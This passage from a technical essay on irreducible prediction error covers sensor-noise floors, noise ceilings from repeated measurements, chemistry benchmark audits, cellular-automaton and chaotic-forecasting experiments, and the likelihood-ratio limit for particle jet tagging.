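*Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026) uses this equation for a single variable, and *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) gives the version for any number of variables. Substituting for K turns it into P² − P − R = 0, so

P = (1 + √(1 + 4R))/2

With R = 1, P is 1.618. The next reading also contains a new sensor error, so its variance is P + R, or 2.618. This raises the floor from 1.42 to 1.90 nats.

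Uncertainty about the quantity's present value accounts for 0.618 of the 1.618 increase in variance, and noise in the reading to be predicted accounts for the other 1. In nats, the split depends on the order in which we add the two sources. If we add the uncertainty first, it raises the floor by 0.24 nats, to 1.66, and the noise then adds another 0.24. If we add the noise first, it adds 0.35 nats and the uncertainty then adds 0.13.

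| Sensor variance R | Variance of the estimate of the present position | Variance of the next reading | Floor (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 1.51 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 2.62 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 2.70 | 13.70 | 2.73 |
| 100 | 9.51 | 110.51 | 3.77 |

The two sources add about the same variance when the sensor is accurate, but nearly all of the increase comes from the target when the sensor is poor. At R = 100, a single reading gives the position with a variance of 100, while the filter's estimate has a variance of only 9.5 because the filter averages over many readings. The fraction K falls from 0.62 at R = 1 to about 0.10 at R = 100. *Causal adaptive intensity estimation* proves more generally that when the sensor is much noisier than the motion, K is roughly the square root of the step variance divided by the sensor variance.

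### Digits below the noise

A sensor rounds its readings to steps of some size s. This rounding adds an error with a variance of about s²/12, so the step size changes the floor. The results for the random walk with R = 1 are as follows.

| Recording step | Floor for the next recorded reading (bits) | Variance of the position estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.77 | 0.655 |
| 1/2 | 3.75 | 0.627 |
| 1/4 | 4.74 | 0.620 |
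| 1/8 | 5.74 | 0.619 |
| 1/1024 | 12.74 | 0.618 |

Each halving of the step adds about one bit to the loss, as the ε-entropy of noise implies. Reducing the step from 1 to 1/1024 adds ten bits of loss per reading but improves the position estimate by only 6%.

Noise also limits how far astronomers can compress images without losing data. Pence, Seaman and White (2009), in *Lossless Astronomical Image Compression and the Effects of Noise*, estimate the incompressible part of each pixel as log₂(σ√12) bits, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, measured in recording steps. A 16-bit image with σ = 18 has about 6 such bits per pixel. If a compression program needs one more bit per pixel for everything else, it can shrink the file by a factor of 2.3 at most. The formula is exact for noise spread evenly over a range. Normally distributed noise with the same σ has about a quarter of a bit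 more entropy, but real telescope images followed the formula closely.

Weather archives also store many digits that contain little information. *Compressing atmospheric data into its real information content*, by Klöwer, Razinger and colleagues, examined data from the Copernicus Atmosphere Monitoring Service, a European service that tracks the composition of the air. Most variables had fewer than 7 bits of real information per value. In a 2022 conference abstract, Klöwer and colleagues add that many of the last bits in the stored numbers vary independently and have high entropy. A model trained to predict every stored bit would therefore have a high loss even if it had learned everything about the atmosphere that can be learned from the archive. Losses are comparable only if the data have the same precision.

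### Learning from noisy targets

A model trained only on noisy readings can still learn to estimate the true value better than any single reading does. Let x be the true value, y = x + e a noisy reading of it, and f the model's output. If e averages zero whatever the inputs are, and is independent of them and of x, the cross term in the squared error vanishes:

average of (f − y)² = average of (f − x)² + variance of e

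The last term does not depend on the model, so the output that best predicts the noisy reading is also the best estimate of the true value.

Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues (2018) used this in *Noise2Noise* to train image-cleaning networks without any clean images. They added noise to photographs, with a standard deviation that varied at random between 0 and 50 brightness levels (out of 255), and trained a network to turn one noisy copy of a photograph into another. On three sets of test images with a noise standard deviation of 25, the network scored 31.61 decibels on average, against 31.63 for a network trained with clean targets. Both scores correspond to a typical error of about 6.7 brightness levels, roughly a quarter of the error in the noisy images.

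This success is hard to see in the loss. Measured against targets as noisy as those test images, the network's mean squared error would be about 670, of which 625 is noise in the target, so restoring every image perfectly would lower the loss by only 7%. Lehtinen and colleagues note that the training loss did not fall even though the network was learning to remove noise. In the random walk with R = 100, the best model likewise has a root-mean-square error of about 10.5 when predicting the next reading, but only about 3.1 when estimating the present position.

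Noisy targets can even be the better choice when the number of measurements is limited. Lehtinen and colleagues compared ways of using 2,000 noisy exposures, with each clean picture made by averaging 19 of them. The usual approach gives 100 scenes, each with one noisy and one clean picture. Training on every possible pairing of the noisy exposures within each scene improved the results by several tenths of a decibel. Photographing 1,000 scenes twice each improved them by several tenths more. For a fixed number of training pairs, though, clean targets are still slightly better, because the noise in the targets averages out completely only with unlimited data, as *Lightweight Data-Free Denoising for Detail-Preserving Biomedical Image Restoration* (2025) points out.

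The method fails if the errors do not average to zero. When random text covered parts of the pictures, a network trained on squared error shifted its output towards the average colour of the text. Training on absolute error solved this, because the best output is then the median of the readings, and most readings of any given pixel were free of text. No choice of loss can correct a sensor that always reads two degrees too high, since every target has the same error.

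Noise in the test data cannot average out in this way, because the model is scored against each test reading separately. In *Are we fitting data or noise?*, Crusius, Cipcigan and Biggin (2024) point out that a chemistry model may become more accurate than its training data, but that this will usually go unnoticed because the test data are just as noisy. They suggest training on plentiful noisy data and testing on a smaller set of careful measurements.

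### Hidden variables

The effect of a variable on the target looks random when the variable is missing from the predictor's inputs. *RiboUnmix* (2026), a paper on modelling how cells translate genes into proteins, notes that the error floor may include unmeasured biological differences as well as experimental noise. The two cannot be distinguished from the error alone, but they have different remedies. Repeating a measurement reduces noise, while only a new kind of measurement or a longer record can reveal a hidden variable.

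For example, suppose a camera photographs a pendulum 12 times per swing, and its position varies smoothly between −1 and 1. A single photograph shows where the pendulum is but not which way it is moving. The lowest achievable squared error for the next position is then 0.125 on average, compared with 0.5 for someone who has no photograph. Two photographs remove the error completely, because for this timing

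next position = 1.73 × latest position − previous position

where 1.73 is the square root of 3. The hidden variable, velocity, was present in the history all along.

If each position has an independent error with variance 0.01, the same rule predicts the next true position with an error variance of 3 × 0.01 + 0.01, or 0.04. Fitting a swing of known period to 120 readings reduces the variance to about 0.0002, and more readings would reduce it further, because an undamped pendulum keeps repeating the same motion. Old readings are less useful for the random walk, which has no such regularity. At R = 1, each reading gets 0.38 times the weight of the one after it in the filter's estimate, so readings more than a few steps old add almost nothing.

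Past readings also cannot reveal a variable that has not yet affected them. The storeroom's temperature record contains no sign that somebody is about to open the door. The same problem affects AI weather models, whose training data leave out many variables.

### Takens' theorem

Takens' theorem gives conditions under which history makes up for hidden variables completely. Suppose a deterministic system moves smoothly on a bounded set of states of dimension m, and a sensor records a single number o that depends smoothly on the state. Collect 2m + 1 readings at equal intervals τ:

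(o(t), o(t − τ), …, o(t − 2mτ))

For almost any choice of sensor, each state of the system corresponds to exactly one such list of readings, and the correspondence is smooth in both directions. The latest 2m + 1 readings therefore determine the present state, and hence the next reading. With noise-free readings of a suitable variable, the sensor floor is zero, like the perfect-knowledge floor. For the three Lorenz equations, seven readings of one variable are enough.

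Z in the Lorenz equations is an exception to "almost any". Reversing the signs of X and Y leaves Z unchanged, so two paths that mirror each other produce identical records of Z. No record of Z, however long, can therefore show which of the two steady states the path is circling.

Sensor noise makes the theorem much less useful. The theorem guarantees that the readings determine the state, but it doesn't limit how much errors in the readings grow when the state is calculated from them. If changing a hidden variable by 1 shifts the readings by only 0.01, a sensor error of 0.01 becomes an error of 1 in the estimate of that variable.

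Averaging over a long record does not solve this in a chaotic system, because the errors in old readings grow on the way to the present. Under the doubling rule, a reading with a small error variance R gives an estimate of the state with variance 4R one step later and 16R two steps later. Combining all the readings gives a total precision of (1/R)(1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 4/(3R), so even an endless record only reduces the variance of the present state from R to 0.75R. The variance of the next state is then 4 × 0.75R = 3R, and sensor noise raises the variance of the next reading to 4R. Since ½ log₂ 4 = 1, the floor in this case is the entropy of the sensor noise plus one bit per step, the entropy rate of the doubling rule.

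Takens' theorem applies equally to all suitable sensors, but noise makes some much better than others. Topel (2026), in *Kolmogorov–Sinai entropies identify optimal observables for prediction and dynamics reconstruction*, proposes choosing the variable whose record has the lowest estimated Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, since errors should grow more slowly in it. To test this, Topel used a neural network to rebuild a system's full state from the record of one variable, then compared the variables' ranking by estimated entropy with their ranking by reconstruction error. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings agree completely.

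| System | Variables compared | Rank correlation without added noise | With added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz equations | 20 | −0.33 (not significant) | 0.62 at a noise variance of 0.1% of the signal's; near zero at 10% |
| Three-species food chain | 20 | 0.62 | −0.05 at 0.1% |
| Simulated chain molecule (24 carbon atoms) | 21 | 0.89 | 0.97 at 10% |

The molecule gives the strongest support. Its 21 variables were the distances from the first carbon atom to the fourth and each one after it. The shortest distance had the highest entropy, 0.71, and an error of 0.109 nanometres. The longest had the lowest entropy, 0.38, and an error of 0.094 nanometres. But the end-to-end distance may contain more information about the shape of the whole chain, in which case entropy would not be the reason for its lower error.

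The theory is also weak because Topel's proof assumes that every variable satisfies Takens' theorem. All such variables have the same Lyapunov exponents, so their true entropies cannot differ. Topel acknowledges that the theorem predicts no ordering when the records are equivalent, and says this is why the noise-free Lorenz test showed no correlation. But 11 of the 20 Lorenz variables, including Z, stay the same when X and Y change sign, so the 20 cannot all have reconstructed the system equally well. The method looks like a useful rule of thumb for noisy, incompletely sampled systems, but it needs to be tested on more of them.

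### Noise ceilings from repeated measurements

In the examples so far, we knew the size of the noise. With real data, researchers estimate it by measuring the same thing more than once. Suppose each reading is the sum of a signal, which is the same every time, and an independent error. The signal is the only thing that two readings share, so their covariance is the signal variance. Dividing by the variance of a reading gives their correlation:

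correlation between repeats = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

This ratio, the noise ceiling, is also the largest share of the variance in single readings (R²) that any model could explain. The highest possible correlation between a model's predictions and the readings is the square root of the ceiling, because only the readings contain noise, as *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment* (2026) explains. In the storeroom, the signal variance is 4 and the noise variance is 0.25, so the readings of two thermometers have a correlation of 0.94. A perfect model would explain 94% of the variance in one thermometer's readings, and its predictions would have a correlation of 0.97 with them. Averaging n readings divides the noise variance by n, which raises the ceiling.

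R², the share of variance explained, is the square of the correlation, but the two are easily confused. *TRIBE* (2025), which presents a model that predicts brain activity in people watching films, used two films that each participant watched twice to estimate the highest correlation the model could reach with the recordings. The model's correlation was 0.54 of that maximum, and the paper concluded that the model captures 54% of the explainable variance. Squaring 0.54 gives a share closer to 30%.

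Brain research relies heavily on noise ceilings because its recordings are very noisy. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood flow in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels. *CNeuroMod-THINGS, a densely-sampled fMRI dataset for visual neuroscience* (2025) reports recordings from four people who each saw thousands of images three times. It estimates a voxel's noise as the variance across the three viewings of an image, averaged over images, and treats the rest of the voxel's variance as signal. Each person's ceilings are based on between 3,247 and 4,179 images.

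In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) derived formulas for four common estimators of the noise ceiling and checked them on simulated recordings with a known ceiling and on three real datasets. When every repetition produces the same underlying response, the standard methods for averaged recordings are accurate, except that they overestimate the ceiling for voxels with weak signals and short recordings. When the response itself varies between repetitions, the estimates are too low.

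In one of the datasets, the repetitions were 16 people watching the same 48-minute television episode. The estimators treat differences between people's brain responses as noise, but a model fitted separately to each person can predict them. Maier and colleagues conclude that in such cases the true ceiling for averaged recordings could lie anywhere between the estimate and 1. A fifth method predicts one person's recording from everyone else's and extrapolates to an unlimited number of people. Its estimates were also too low in their simulations, which may explain why published models often score above their estimated ceiling. Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range when only a lower bound on the ceiling is available.

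### Audits of chemistry data

Crusius and colleagues applied the same idea to nine datasets for training models of drugs, molecules and materials. They estimated each dataset's measurement error, mostly from repeated measurements. They then added random errors of that size to the data and scored the result as if it were a model's predictions. This score is the maximum bound, the score a perfect model would get. For a more realistic bound, they assumed the model's own error is as large as the measurement error. Six of the nine datasets show the range of results.

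| Dataset | Score | Maximum bound | Realistic bound | Best published model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permeability of gut cells to drugs | Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Permeability to ring-shaped molecules | R² | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Binding to the enzyme BACE-1, yes or no | Chance of ranking a binder above a non-binder | 0.84 | Not defined | 0.86 |
| Chemical reaction yields | R² | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
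| Solubility in water | Mean absolute error | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Band gaps of materials | Mean absolute error | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

Three models beat the maximum bound, and the reaction-yield model beat the realistic one. Models still had room to improve on the other five datasets, including the three not shown. A score above the maximum bound means that the bound or the test is flawed. For gut cells, the error estimate of 0.42 came from a separate comparison of 10 compounds in seven laboratories. An actual error of 0.34 would put the model within the bound. For the ring-shaped molecules, the test set was a random sample, so it probably contained close relatives of molecules in the training set. Such leakage is common. Chemistry World's *Benchmark flaws may be distorting AI drug-discovery leaderboards* reports that an audit of 51 drug-discovery datasets found overlaps between training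 and test data, and conflicting values for the same item, that can change which method appears best.

A bound on prediction error can also be far too high. Chemists have long put the error in solubility measurements at 0.6 to 0.8 log units, so two laboratories might differ by a factor of four to six. *DISSOLVR* (2026) treats this range as the limit for any model and advises caution about lower errors, which may come from cleaner data, leakage or errors shared between measurements. In *SC3*, Ramani, Arora and colleagues (2026) reported a much lower figure. They cleaned a database down to 101,535 measurements and found 481 combinations of substance and solvent with reliable values from at least two independent sources. The average gap between sources was 0.106 log units, or about 28%.

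Ramani and colleagues describe this as roughly six times tighter than the usual figure, but the comparison is uneven because 0.106 is an average absolute gap, while chemists normally score models by root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight. The root-mean-square gap in the same data is 0.182, or 0.356 with the sources judged unreliable included. The old range is still too high for this database, but by a factor of about two to four rather than six.

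The main result still holds after this correction. On test substances absent from the training data, the best of 31 models had an error of 0.561, averaged over solvents. The root-mean-square disagreement between sources for that test set was 0.102. The models were therefore far from the noise ceiling, although they appeared to have reached it by the old standard.

Ramani and colleagues also trained models on increasing amounts of data and fitted a curve with a constant term to the errors. The constants, which estimate the error with unlimited data, were 0.28 to 0.77 log units above the measurement floor, so more data of the same kind would not have closed the gap. Pretraining one model on about a million solubility-related values from quantum-chemistry calculations lowered its error, so at least part of the plateau was reducible. A plateau in a model's loss can thus lie well above the irreducible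 loss, and detecting the gap here required repeated measurements.

### What repeated measurements miss

Repeated measurements reveal only the errors that differ between them. If both thermometers in the storeroom always read one degree too high, comparing their readings won't reveal the error. An error that varies from day to day but affects both thermometers alike, such as one caused by sunlight falling on their shelf, counts as signal. Suppose this shared error has a variance of 0.25, the same as each thermometer's own noise. The correlation between the thermometers is then 4.25/4.5, or 0.94, but the true temperature, with its variance of 4, accounts for only 4/4.5, or 89%, of the variance in the readings. Maier and colleagues likewise find that noise shared between repetitions inflates every estimator they studied.

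Some inputs let a model predict the shared error. A model given weather data could learn when the sun heats the shelf, and would then score above 89% without predicting the room's actual temperature any better. The same may happen in chemistry. If one laboratory measured an impure sample in ten solvents, and nine of those results are in the training data, a model can learn the effect of the impurity and predict it in the tenth.

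Repeated measurements also hold constant many things that are missing from the model's input. The solubility of a solid depends on how its molecules pack into a crystal, and some substances have several crystal forms. Laboratories that happen to use the same form will agree closely. A model that receives only the molecule's structure has no information about which form they used, so its error floor is higher than an estimate based on their agreement.

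The largest gap between a noise ceiling and the error floor of a forecast comes from predicting ahead in time. Two thermometers side by side will give similar readings tomorrow, even if tomorrow's temperature is hard to predict today. The difference between their readings measures the noise in the target but not the error that chaos, random change and hidden variables add to the forecast. In the random walk with R = 1, pairs of simultaneous readings would give a noise variance of 1, while the floor for the next reading is 2.62. Measuring the error added to the forecast by repetition would require returning the system to the same state and letting it run again, which is possible in a simulation but not in the atmosphere.

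## Tests on simulated systems whose floor is known

A researcher who writes a simulation chooses its rule, its starting states and what data the model receives. The researcher can therefore calculate the floor and measure how far above it a trained model's loss stays. These tests show whether a model whose loss has stopped falling has learned everything it could.

### Randomness for a predictor with limited time

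In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi and colleagues define two quantities for a predictor with limited computing time. Take a dataset X and consider every program that can, within T steps, draw samples from a probability distribution over possible datasets and calculate the probability of any one of them. Among these, choose the program P that minimises

length of P in bits + average of log₂(1/P(X))

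The first term is the length of the model's description, and the second is the length of the data when encoded with the model. For the program that minimizes their sum, the second term is the time-bounded entropy of X, which is how random X appears to a time-bounded predictor. The program's length is the epiplexity, the amount of structure such a predictor can learn from the data.

If the shortest program for the 90% coin takes 500 bits, a million flips have an epiplexity of about 500 bits and a time-bounded entropy of about 469,000 bits. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have almost none of either. Time-bounded entropy can be slightly higher than the computation floor, because a longer program that predicts a little better may save fewer bits than its extra length adds. The difference per reading shrinks as the dataset grows.

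The theorem that Finzi and colleagues prove about pseudorandom generators can now be stated exactly. If a generator stretches k bits of true entropy into n bits of output, then for any predictor whose running time grows no faster than a power of the input's length,

n − 2 − nε < time-bounded entropy ≤ n + c

where c is a constant and ε is the tiny advantage that a fast test can have in telling the output from true randomness. The epiplexity is at most c + nε, so there is almost nothing to learn either. The reason is that no model can have an average loss below n bits on n truly random bits. If a fast model had a clearly lower loss on the generator's output, anyone could use that loss to tell the output from random bits, and a secure generator rules out such a test.

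The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which a computer can calculate quickly but cannot feasibly reverse. Much of cryptography depends on the same assumption, and nobody has proved it.

Finzi and colleagues estimate the two quantities for real datasets by training neural networks. The final loss gives the time-bounded entropy. The area between the loss curve and the final loss gives a rough estimate of the epiplexity, treating each bit of loss removed during training as information now stored in the model. A stricter method counts the bits needed to make a second network follow the first one's training. The rough estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

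### Cellular automata

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, and a rule gives a result of 0 or 1 for each, so there are 256 rules. Under Rule 30, a cell becomes 1 if its left neighbour is 1 and both the cell and its right neighbour are 0, or if its left neighbour is 0 and at least one of the other two is 1. Otherwise it becomes 0.

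Finzi and colleagues gave language models a row of 64 cells from a cellular automaton and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later. The starting row determines the answer, so the floor on the loss is zero for every rule. Under Rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, the models soon predicted almost perfectly. Under Rule 54, which produces patterns that move and collide, the loss fell slowly and kept falling as computing power increased. Under Rule 30, the loss did not fall at all. The models gave each cell even odds of being on or off, and their loss curve would have looked the same if the cells had been random.

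Whether a model writes out intermediate steps can matter as much as its size. In a second test with Rule 54, one group of models predicted the row 64 steps ahead directly, while another also wrote out the row after every four steps. With little computing power, the second group did worse. Above a certain amount of computing power, that group's epiplexity suddenly fell, as did the combined length of the model and the data encoded with it. Finzi and colleagues think these models had found the simple rule and were applying it repeatedly, whereas the others had learned a growing collection of approximate patterns. Writing out the row every 8, 16 or 32 steps gave no advantage.

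In another experiment, the models had to predict the state of a 32-cell row after four steps of Rule 30 without seeing the first h cells of the starting row, with h between 0 and 5. There are 2^h equally likely ways to fill in the missing cells. If each leads to a different result, the floor is h bits for the whole row. The loss converged to h bits in every case, and larger models or more data did not lower it further.

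The amount of computing it took to reach this floor grew exponentially with h, as expected if the model tries all 2^h possibilities and discards those that conflict with earlier output cells. Five hidden cells give only 32 possibilities. At the same rate of growth, no computer could reach the floor with fifty hidden cells, even though the floor would be only 50 bits.

Hidden information is sometimes easier to recover than this. In a similar test, each symbol in a sequence was drawn at random from a set of eight, with probabilities that depended on the previous symbol. The model saw the probabilities for some previous symbols and had to estimate the others from the 512-symbol sequence itself. Its loss came close to the theoretical minimum. It first learned to use the probabilities it was given, and later to estimate the missing ones by counting what had followed each symbol so far.

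The clearest separation between a plateau and the floor comes from predicting the same data in two orders. The total entropy of a starting row X and a later row Y does not depend on which comes first:

H(X) + H(Y|X) = H(Y) + H(X|Y)

Finzi and colleagues trained models on pairs of rows separated by eight steps of Rule 30. The loss reached the Shannon entropy when the earlier row came first, but was still above it at the end of training when the later row came first. They also proved that some such gap must exist for any one-way function that maps rows to rows without collisions. Researchers believe that Rule 30 is hard to reverse, but this is unproven, so a better model might close the gap in this experiment.

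A model with a higher loss may even have learned more that is useful. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games and found that putting the final board before the moves gave both a higher loss and a higher epiplexity than putting the moves first. After further training on new tasks, the board-first models were clearly better at judging which side was ahead and about equally good at chess puzzles.

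### The Lorenz system after 30 Lyapunov times

Finzi and colleagues also trained a language model on the Lorenz equations. Given a starting state drawn at random from a cube 40 units wide, it predicted the state 30 Lyapunov times later, with 10 bits for each coordinate. A second model predicted the later state without seeing the starting state. The two had almost the same loss and estimated epiplexity, so the starting state barely helped. But 3,000 samples from the first model formed nearly the same butterfly shape as 3,000 points from the real system. The model had learned a reasonable approximation of the invariant measure, which is the best forecast that far ahead.

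Limited computing power may have had little to do with this result, because the starting state was also rounded to 10 bits per coordinate, or steps of about 0.04 units. By Pesin's identity, the system uses up about 1.44 bits of the starting state per Lyapunov time, so 10 bits last for about seven Lyapunov times. If the simulated path began from the unrounded state, no amount of computing power could have produced a useful forecast at 30 Lyapunov times, and the model's loss was close to its sensor floor. Errors grow by a factor of about 10^13 over that time, so a test of computing limits would have to supply the starting state to about 16 decimal digits.

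### Forecasting chaotic systems a model has never seen

Some models forecast much further than a few Lyapunov times. *Panda* (Lai, Bao and Gilpin, 2025) cites several earlier studies, including Gilpin's 2023 comparison of forecasting methods, in which models trained on one chaotic system's past predicted its future well beyond the usual timescale of predictability. These results are consistent with the theory because simulated data have no sensor noise and computers commonly store numbers to about 16 digits. At that precision, an error in the last digit takes about 37 Lyapunov times to grow to the size of the signal.

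Lai and colleagues later took on the harder task of forecasting a system absent from the training data after seeing only a short stretch of its behaviour. They began with 129 known chaotic systems, including the Lorenz equations. They altered the parameters at random, coupled the systems in pairs and kept the results that passed several tests for chaos, which gave about 20,000 new systems for training. They held back 20 of the original systems and all their descendants, which gave 9,300 systems for testing. Panda, a model with 21 million parameters, forecast the test systems better than general-purpose forecasting models with up to 200 million.

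In *ChaosNexus*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the same collection and compared it with many others. Their measure of forecast error divides each error by the average size of the forecast and the true value, and runs from 0 to 200. They also compared the long-run distribution and fractal dimension of each model's forecasts with those of the true system, using the KL divergence for the distributions. Lower is better in every column.

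| Method | Forecast error over 128 steps | Forecast error over 512 steps | Mismatch in long-run distribution | Error in fractal dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNexus | 68.9 | 100.3 | 1.2 | 0.20 |
| Panda | 69.6 | 102.3 | 2.4 | 0.23 |
| Chronos (large), further trained on chaotic systems | 69.8 | 100.8 | 2.7 | 0.21 |
| DynaMix, trained on chaotic systems | 70.4 | 103.0 | 6.9 | 0.15 |
| Chronos (large), a general-purpose model | 82.7 | 103.0 | 11.7 | 0.22 |
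| Context parroting | 92.1 | 114.4 | 6.1 | 0.11 |

The top four differ by 1.5 points over 128 steps, less than the margin of error on ChaosNexus's score (3.1 points). Training on chaotic systems made a much larger difference, as the two Chronos rows show. ChaosNexus best matches the long-run distribution. The 128 steps do not correspond to a fixed number of Lyapunov times, because Lai and colleagues scaled time by each system's main period of oscillation.

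Context parroting, in the last row, involves no training. It finds the earlier stretch of the record most similar to the latest few readings and copies what came next. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context Parroting*, proposed it as a baseline after noticing that Chronos often forecasts chaotic systems this way. They tested it on 135 chaotic systems with 30 readings per Lyapunov time. Each method received 512 readings of one variable, or about 17 Lyapunov times, and forecast the next 10 Lyapunov times. Parroting had lower errors than Chronos, DynaMix and four other pretrained models, and used a tiny fraction of the computation.

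The two comparisons give different rankings, since Chronos and DynaMix both beat parroting in the short-term forecasts of Liu and colleagues. The comparisons used different systems and sampling rates, and Zhang and Gilpin had every model forecast each variable separately, so no model could use one variable to help predict another. Neither ranking is likely to hold for chaotic systems in general. Still, parroting has the lowest error in fractal dimension in the table even though it only copies, so a realistic-looking long forecast is weak evidence that a model has learned the system's equations.

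Copying is also limited by the length of the record. If the system's states fill a set of fractal dimension d, the closest match among L past states is typically at a distance proportional to L^(−1/d). With this distance as the initial error in the horizon formula, a record ten times longer extends the forecast by ln(10)/d Lyapunov times, or about 1.1 for the Lorenz system, where d is just over 2. Extending the Lorenz forecast by ten Lyapunov times would require a record almost a billion times longer. Zhang and Gilpin use this dependence on fractal dimension to explain why language models' forecasts of such systems improve, following a power law, as the record they are given gets longer.

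The floor in these tests is far lower than any of the scores. After 10 Lyapunov times, a forecaster with the exact equations and a state accurate to seven digits would have an error of only about 0.2% of the signal's standard deviation. Zhang and Gilpin found that pretrained models trained to minimise squared error, such as TimesFM and Time-MoE, drift towards the average at long lead times. The average is the right forecast when nothing more can be predicted, but here the data contained enough information to predict much more. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) reports that Panda accurately predicts several cycles of a simulated food chain, but its long forecasts can drift to a constant state.

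Liu and colleagues varied the model and the training data separately. Increasing the model from 2.8 million to 52.6 million parameters roughly halved the error over 128 steps. More data from the same systems hardly helped, but more kinds of system, with the amount of data from each held fixed, helped substantially, as Lai and colleagues had also found. This is because a longer record of a familiar system mostly repeats a rule already in the training data, while the test systems follow other rules. Much of the error therefore came from too little variety in training and too small a model rather than from chaos.

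### Particle jets with a known optimum

Particle physicists have built a similar test for classification. When protons collide at the Large Hadron Collider, the quarks and gluons they release turn into narrow sprays of particles called jets. Physicists use classifiers called taggers to separate the rare jets that come from top quarks, which are very heavy particles, from the far more common jets that come from light quarks and gluons.

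For any jet x, the best possible score is the likelihood ratio

p(x given a top quark) / p(x given an ordinary quark or gluon)

The likelihood ratio of a jet is its probability among top jets divided by its probability among ordinary ones. Neyman and Pearson proved that no other score accepts fewer ordinary jets while accepting the same share of top jets. Nobody can calculate these probabilities for real jets, so Geuskens, Gite and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging*, trained two generative models of the kind used for text, one on 10 million simulated top jets and the other on 10 million simulated ordinary ones. Each model builds a jet particle by particle, so the probability of the whole jet is the product of the probabilities at each step. They then used the models to generate new jets whose likelihood ratio they could calculate exactly.

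They trained several leading taggers on 10 million of these jets from each class. With the threshold set to accept half the top jets, the best taggers wrongly accepted about one ordinary jet in 550, while the likelihood ratio accepted one in 3,300. Using 10 million training jets per class instead of 1 million only slightly improved the tagger they tested. When the jets were cut down to their first one or two particles, the tagger reached the optimum, but it fell short once more than five particles were included.

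Pang, Faroughy and colleagues (2025), in *SURFing to the Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging*, dispute what this gap means. They built an improved text-style generator and found an even larger gap. They then tried a generator based on flow matching, which moves random points smoothly into the shape of a jet and also gives each jet a probability. On jets from this generator, the best tagger came within a factor of two of the optimum.

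To decide between the two, Pang and colleagues treated the flow-matching jets as the truth and trained the text-style generator on them, so the true likelihood ratio was known. The generator's likelihood ratio separated top jets from ordinary jets far better than the true ratio did, so the generator had added differences that were not in its training data. It also fitted its training jets better than new ones, and the exaggeration grew by orders of magnitude when the training set was smaller. They suspect the generator was partly memorising particular combinations of particles.

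Because the two classes hardly overlap, a small modelling error can greatly change the false-positive rate. Pang and colleagues illustrate this with two ten-dimensional normal distributions whose means are 0 and 1 in every dimension. The best test that accepts half of one class wrongly accepts about one in 1,300 of the other. Moving the means to −0.1 and 1.1 cuts that rate to about one in 13,500. The shift is hard to notice, because a classifier ranks a shifted sample above an original one only about 59% of the time.

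The objection is convincing, though not decisive, for the original simulated jets. A classifier can partly distinguish the flow-matching jets from the originals, and Pang and colleagues accept that their generator and the taggers may both miss the same subtle features. But the gap that Geuskens and colleagues found is real for the jets they generated, whatever its origin. Many different taggers levelled off at similar scores on those jets, and all were at least six times worse than the known optimum.

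Koller and Reyes-González (2026), in *The fundamental limit of jet tagging*, applied the text-style method to jets from W, Z and Higgs particles. The gap was much smaller, and in some cases it nearly closed. They suggest that these jets resemble ordinary ones more closely and so contain less information for a tagger to miss. The smaller gap is also consistent with the objection, because a modelling error exaggerates the separation between classes less when they overlap more. The paper does not claim a definitive limit for any type of jet.

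A third approach is to extrapolate. In *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging*, Vigl, Hartman and colleagues (2026) trained taggers on training sets of different sizes to sort the original simulated jets into ten types. They fitted the log loss as a constant floor plus a term that shrinks as a power of D, the number of training jets. The estimated floor depends strongly on the inputs.

| Inputs | Estimated floor (nats) | 68% interval |
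|---|---|---|
| Momentum and direction of 40 particles | 0.74 | 0.67–0.77 |
| All 21 features of 10 particles | 0.59 | 0.57–0.61 |
| All 21 features of 40 particles | 0.33 | 0.30–0.34 |
| All 21 features of 128 particles | 0.32 | 0.29–0.34 |

The extra features include the type of each particle and how far its track passes from the collision point. They lower the floor by more than half, while the exponent on D, the number of jets, stays between 0.21 and 0.26. With all the inputs, the fitted curve is 0.32 + 5.79/D^0.22. At 100 million jets it gives a loss of about 0.42, roughly a quarter of which is still reducible. Halving the reducible part would take about 23 times as many jets. A curve this shallow is easy to mistake for a plateau, which may partly explain why ten times more data seemed to help so little in the earlier study.

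### How often a plateau is the floor

Eight of the tests above compare a trained model with a floor or an optimum that the researchers could calculate.

| Test | Did the model reach the floor? |
|---|---|
| Rule 15, 48 steps ahead | Yes |
| Rule 30, 8 steps, earlier row first | Yes |
| Rule 30, 4 steps, up to five hidden cells | Yes |
| Random sequence with hidden probabilities | Very nearly |
| Generated top jets, one or two particles | Yes |
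| Rule 30, 8 steps, later row first | No |
| Rule 30, 48 steps ahead | No, the loss never fell |
| Generated top jets, all particles | No, at least six times too many false positives |

Researchers chose most of these cases to make a point, so five out of eight is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice. Models reached the floor when the calculation was short or a simple method such as counting was enough. They missed it when the answer required many steps in a row, reversing the process, or very fine detail spread over many particles. In the failures, the loss curve alone did not show that there was more to learn.

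Running a known law forwards is usually the easy part of forecasting from physical measurements. The harder part comes first, when the forecaster must infer the state that produced the incomplete readings. In the experiment with hidden cells, each extra unknown bit multiplied the computing needed for this inference.

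## Floors fitted in scaling laws for images, video and weather

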